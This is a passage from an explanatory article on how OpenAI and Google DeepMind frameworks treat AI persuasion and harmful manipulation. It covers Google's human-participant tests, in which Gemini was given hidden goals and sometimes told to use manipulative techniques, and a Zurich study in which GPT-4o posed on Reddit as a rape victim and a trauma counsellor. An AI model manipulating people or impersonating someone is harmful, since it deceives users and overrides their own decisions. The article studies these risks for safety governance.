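OpenAI (2025) went further in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, committing not to let anyone use its models for targeted or scaled manipulation, political or otherwise. On 29 October 2026 it published another edition, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* and organised around five values. One of these is human agency, which means that models should help users make their own decisions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this edition with the previous text and found no change in the "red line" principles, which include the commitment on manipulation.

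The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but they may behave differently. OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the 2026 edition, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

OpenAI also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates misuse, including influence operations. These rules have an advantage over training a model to refuse, because OpenAI can consider who is using a text and why. It may notice, for example, that one customer runs fifty fake accounts. But the rules work only if OpenAI notices the misuse. When someone copies text from ChatGPT and posts it on another company's website, OpenAI may see the request without seeing the campaign it belongs to.

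The measures aimed at society as a whole mostly concerned content provenance, which means attaching a record of origin to media. OpenAI sits on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry group that develops a standard for such records, and said it was supporting state legislation on provenance in Florida and California. These records can help expose a fake video of a candidate, but they do much less to address persuasion in a long conversation with a chatbot, because the user already knows that the words come from a machine.

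OpenAI said it would continue to study its models' persuasive and "relational" capabilities, including their effects on emotional well-being. It didn't name any finding that would require it to delay a model.

### Usage rules and release thresholds

A usage rule limits what people may do with a model, while a release threshold determines whether the developer may offer it at all. If OpenAI had trained a model as persuasive as a national leader, the 2023 framework would have required the company to test for this and withhold the model until safeguards lowered its risk rating.

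Version 2 doesn't require OpenAI to run the tests. If its staff discovered how persuasive the model was anyway, OpenAI could delay the release, but that result alone wouldn't require it to. Its rules would forbid a political campaign from using the model on voters. OpenAI could close the campaign's account if it found out, but it couldn't use that method to stop someone who had stolen a copy of the model.

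OpenAI still tracks cybersecurity, where a capability threshold has affected its research. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might meet the "critical" threshold. It kept a significant number of Astra-related and cyber-related research workloads on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed the "critical" rating and said the model required stronger safeguards. The rules on campaigning and lobbying set no level of persuasive ability that would trigger a similar process.

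Thresholds have their own weaknesses. OpenAI's leadership can reject its Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the company can rewrite the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it was doing so again in August 2026. The published ratings for persuasion never rose above "medium", so they never gave OpenAI a reason to hold back a model. Usage rules apply to every model from its first day, including the "medium" ones that the 2023 thresholds let through. OpenAI could have kept both thresholds and usage rules, and its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does include harmful manipulation among its risk tiers.

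### Objections to the removal

Mowshowitz had considered persuasion one of the best inclusions in the 2023 framework, especially since similar frameworks from other companies lacked it. He agreed that society and other teams at OpenAI should handle much of the "medium" risk. But he saw no way for society to protect people from a model at the "critical" level, and he thought OpenAI should not leave the "high" level to others either. He thought OpenAI's concerns about persuasion were "mundane and reversible", but that the future threat would not stay that way.

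He argued that companies should track a risk long before it becomes a problem, because otherwise they may start too late. He was not claiming that existing models were dangerous persuaders, and had estimated that GPT-4 Turbo, a model from November 2023, was "low" in persuasion. He also asked o3, then OpenAI's newest model, to assess the company's argument. Its response described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended bringing persuasion back as at least a Research Category. A chatbot's opinion is poor evidence, but the suggestion was reasonable and would have required little of OpenAI, since Research Categories have no thresholds.

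*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected further reactions for Fortune. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings and two other policy institutes, called the framework an example of the technology sector's hubris. She said OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" for children, for people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. This is partly a disagreement about which harms to count. OpenAI's definition starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, so a chatbot that ruined the lives of a few dozen children would fall outside it.

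Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, founded TrueMedia, which offers tools against AI-manipulated content. He thought OpenAI was making a mistake by downgrading deception while language models were becoming more persuasive, and he wondered whether the company was simply chasing revenue. He offered no evidence of that motive, and OpenAI had kept one kind of deception on its research list, though not the kind TrueMedia works on.

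Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed companies publishing their thinking. But she was troubled that a risk might lose priority just as AI systems were getting close to posing it. It's hard to say whether this was happening with persuasion, because OpenAI's tests were too crude to show a gradual rise.

Shyam Krishna, a research leader in AI policy at RAND Europe, was more neutral. He described a shift of approach in which OpenAI might treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators or cover it under its existing rules for models and users. OpenAI's explanation included both. Krishna said it remained to be seen how this would work in politics, where AI's persuasive power was still contested.

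Some of the criticism in the same article had nothing to do with persuasion. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall that the company had updated the framework, but he objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI critic Gary Marcus warned of a race to the bottom after OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That provision applies only to the Tracked Categories.

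### The case for removing it

Goldman and Kahn also quoted a safety researcher from outside OpenAI who supported the change. He asked to remain anonymous because his employer had not authorised him to speak. He thought it reasonable to deal with disinformation and other malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, and that it is more amorphous and ambivalent than the risk that AI will help someone carry out a chemical attack or a hack.

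The point about ambivalence is strong. Few people have an innocent reason to want instructions for a nerve agent, but teachers, doctors and charities all need to persuade. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. A test that measured only belief change would treat that benefit as a danger. The defence works less well against Mowshowitz's main worry, a model that manipulates people on its own initiative, because terms of service bind only human users.

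Stein-Perlman also supported the removal. He thought version 2 of the framework was clearly better than the previous version, with a more sensible account of how tests and safeguards fit together and more attention to misaligned models inside the company. But he called the new version underspecified and "totally inadequate", mainly because OpenAI did not say how confident it had to be that its safeguards would work.

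He wrote in a footnote that dropping the persuasion category seemed right to him. He wasn't very worried about models changing people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus, but he remained somewhat worried about models' capacity for manipulation and deception. A narrower category covering only manipulation and deception would have addressed his concern without counting honest arguments as a risk.

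## Harmful manipulation enters company frameworks, 2025 to 2026

Five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, Google DeepMind added a narrower category, "harmful manipulation", to its safety framework. The category, introduced in version 3.0 on 22 September 2025, excludes honest persuasion. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the addition put the company's earlier research on the mechanisms of manipulation into practice.

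### Google's critical capability level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) relies on critical capability levels, the points at which a model may pose a severe risk unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts over the course of their interactions with it. It must also be reasonable to expect severe harm that would not occur without generative AI.

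A chatbot that talked one investor into a bad fund wouldn't meet this definition, nor would one that changed a million people's minds about a trivial matter such as pizza toppings. Google doesn't list the high-stakes contexts or say how much damage counts as severe, whereas OpenAI gives figures for deaths and financial damage.

Google placed the manipulation level under misuse, next to its levels for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Misuse means someone using a released or stolen model to cause harm, such as a fraudster using a chatbot to manipulate investors. A model that manipulates people without being asked to is misaligned. Google's misalignment levels measure a model's ability to get around oversight and undermine human control, but not how strongly it can influence a person.

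Google calls its manipulation level "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and warns that it may change the level substantially. Google still attached explicit conditions for release to this level, but it attached none to its misalignment levels, which it also called exploratory in version 3.0.

### What happens when a model reaches the level

Google assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. It sets an alert threshold somewhat below the critical level. If a model crosses that threshold, Google works out how close the model is to the critical level, with help from outside experts where needed, and draws up a response plan.

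If the model has reached the critical level, Google develops safeguards, which may include further safety training, monitoring, identity checks on users and action against abusive accounts. It also writes a safety case, a reviewable argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before Google can release the model, but Google can continue developing the model without that approval.

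In its review, Google can consider other companies' models. If a competitor has already released an equally manipulative model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. That may be true of a single release, but two companies could each use the other's model to justify releasing its own.

Google also recommended protecting the model's weights at security level 2 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, the same level it recommended for its cyber and weapons categories. It recommended higher levels for models that greatly accelerate AI research. For manipulation, it reasoned that the harm would develop fairly slowly and that society could defend itself, so very costly security was not worthwhile. OpenAI had given similar reasons for removing persuasion from its framework, but Google used them only to decide how much security to recommend.

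Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared on 17 April. It kept the definition and the exploratory label but raised the recommended security to "level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. The extra measures may include background checks, dedicated insider-threat teams and simulated attacks by skilled hackers.

Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. (They are unrelated to OpenAI's tracked categories.) Google set them for weapons and misalignment but not for manipulation, although it may add others later. For now, a model that helped defraud thousands of people could stay below the only manipulation threshold if Google didn't consider the total harm severe.

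### Testing Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people

Google's tests for this level use human participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and reports results for Gemini 3 Pro, some of which Google had already published in the model's safety report in November 2025. The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 participants from crowd-working platforms: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in each country.

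In the finance studies, participants thought they were trying out an investment platform. They divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US version, between a fund of large established companies and a riskier fund that invested in new technology. Next they learned more about the funds, divided the money again, and said whether they wanted to discuss their strategy with a financial adviser. Finally, they could keep a small real bonus or stake it on the strategy they had chosen. The researchers then revealed that the funds were fictitious.

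The other studies followed the same pattern. In the public policy studies, participants considered a question such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places, and could then sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, one of which typically worked faster but had more worrying side effects. They could ask to speak to a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial pack.

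The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions:

- In the non-AI baseline, participants turned over cards with arguments or reviews.
- Under non-explicit steering, they talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. Its instructions didn't mention manipulative techniques and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- Under explicit steering, Gemini had the same kind of hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.

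The cards also favoured one side, so the study compared a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading material. No group received balanced information or talked to a human persuader.

Akbulut and colleagues measured efficacy and propensity. Efficacy is how often participants changed their beliefs or took an action in line with the model's goal, a proxy for harmful outcomes. Propensity is how often the model used manipulative techniques, whether or not they worked, a proxy for harm from the process. To measure propensity, the researchers used a second language model to search the public policy conversations for eight techniques drawn from El-Sayed and colleagues' list, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

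### What moved people and what didn't

The table gives the odds of each outcome after a conversation with Gemini, divided by the odds after reading the cards. A value of 1 means no difference. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Steering | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing view became much stronger | Explicit | 1.46† | 4.76† | 1.04 |
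| | Non-explicit | 1.39† | 3.53† | 0.73† |
| View switched to the other side | Explicit | 2.10† | 3.44† | 1.42† |
| | Non-explicit | 1.83† | 3.05† | 0.79 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | Explicit | 1.34† | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25† | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked money | Explicit | 1.25 | 1.52† | 1.16 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.38† | 1.02 |

The effects were largest in finance. Among participants who initially preferred the fund that the cards or Gemini argued against, 35% switched after reading the cards, compared with 62% after non-explicit steering and 65% after explicit steering. Effects on behaviour were smaller. Of those who read the cards, 52% staked some of their bonus, compared with 60% and 62% of those who talked to Gemini.

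In health, the model without instructions to manipulate was less effective than the cards at strengthening an existing preference. The researchers suggest that safety training on medical subjects made Gemini duller, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less helpful there. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. A developer testing only one subject would have got a reassuring result in health or an alarming one in finance.

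Results also differed significantly between participants in India and those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health and policy studies, participants in India were more likely to take an action, but their existing views strengthened less often.

Instructions to manipulate changed the model's behaviour much more than its success. In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's responses under explicit steering contained at least one manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Yet the two conditions didn't differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes, and differed on only three of the twelve outcomes across all three subjects.

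Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it used them, and more likely to do so where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on outside sources of information. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may also have used fear and guilt mainly with people who were already resisting it.

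These findings make the efficacy figures harder to interpret. More than nine in ten policy responses under non-explicit steering contained none of the eight techniques, so much of the effect there may have come from ordinary argument. The researchers call the measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. They note that in finance, a conversation may simply have helped participants engage with the technical details.

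The propensity figures depend on the judgement of the second model. Measured against human raters' labels, it was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on deliberately difficult ones. When experts labelled a small sample of the difficult cases, their agreement with the model was slight, and their agreement with lay raters was no better than chance. These results are consistent with El-Sayed and colleagues' warning in 2024 that the line between manipulation and rational persuasion is hard to draw in practice.

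The study has other limits. For ethical reasons, the stakes were small and the harm was imaginary. Participants gave their final answers right after the conversation, so the results don't show how long the changes lasted. The conversations were in text, with one person at a time, and the researchers didn't test whether a model can help someone write propaganda for a wider audience. King (2026) wrote in the company's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. She added that future studies would look at audio, video and images, and at models that can take actions.

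These numbers also don't establish whether a model has reached Google's critical level. An odds ratio of 4.76 for an imaginary investment doesn't show whether a model would cause severe harm, and the framework doesn't give a score at which Google would conclude that it could.

### The European code and OpenAI's second framework

EU rules for AI developers also address harmful manipulation. The AI Act prohibits practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Developers that follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code under the Act, explain how they assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models.

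According to Akbulut and colleagues, both the Act and the code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes, which makes it hard to test for before a model is released. Researchers can't ethically cause participants significant harm in order to measure it, and the real outcomes appear only once people are using the model. Testers can observe a model's behaviour before release, which is one reason Google counts how often a model uses manipulative techniques as well as how often it changes people's minds. Akbulut and colleagues also say that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

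OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to show how it meets the European code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework covers four kinds of systemic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes the last as the "strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy.

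OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of the other three risks. For cyberattacks, the tiers run from help that anyone could find online to a model that breaks into well-defended systems by itself. OpenAI gives no tiers for harmful manipulation, although the risk has an entry under the heading "Risk tiers". It also estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks. Like Google, OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, and it says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk.

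OpenAI and Google use the term "manipulation" for different problems, and each has chosen a method that suits its own. OpenAI says that measures such as monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing a model before release. This makes sense for the campaigns it describes, which a test on volunteers can't reveal. Google's definition concerns conversations between a person and a model, which researchers can reproduce in an experiment.

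But monitoring starts only after the public has access to the model. The company says it won't release a model if the remaining risk is too high. It uses the tiers to judge that risk, but none of them covers manipulation.

The new document also counts as severe a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, far below the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. A large fraud could meet the $1 billion threshold if OpenAI counted it as one incident.

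The *Frontier Governance Framework* is easy to confuse with the Preparedness Framework, which it didn't replace. The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) still listed "harmful persuasion" among the framework's high-risk areas. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* and an article in The Free Press Journal both describe OpenAI's planned rewrite. They cover monitoring, alignment and security, but neither mentions persuasion.

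### How persuasive are the models now?

Anthropic's April 2024 study, *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models*, found that its model Claude 3 was roughly as persuasive as humans. More recent models have done better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems also raised more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm.

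The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. This is a problem for frameworks that cover only manipulation. If the information is accurate and relevant, the AI is using rational persuasion, and a test that counts scare tactics and false promises would miss most of its persuasive power. A campaign could still use that power to give voters a large number of true but one-sided facts.

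Experimental results may not carry over to ordinary life, where people aren't paid to talk with a persuader. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, estimated that AI's overall persuasive ability lies somewhere between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional. Linch defined persuasion broadly, including mass campaigns and building relationships. He gave more weight to the apparently modest effects of AI persuasion in the world than to experiments, which he considered contrived, but held this view with only moderate confidence. He also noted that the donations in the fundraising study were fractions of a pound.

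Linch also described a case in which a laboratory test may have underestimated a model. Researchers in Zurich secretly let GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, the forum used in OpenAI's Reddit test. Its accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds, well above its score in OpenAI's test. In some posts the model pretended to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The study was widely seen as unethical, but someone using a model to manipulate people wouldn't need an ethics board's approval to use the same methods.
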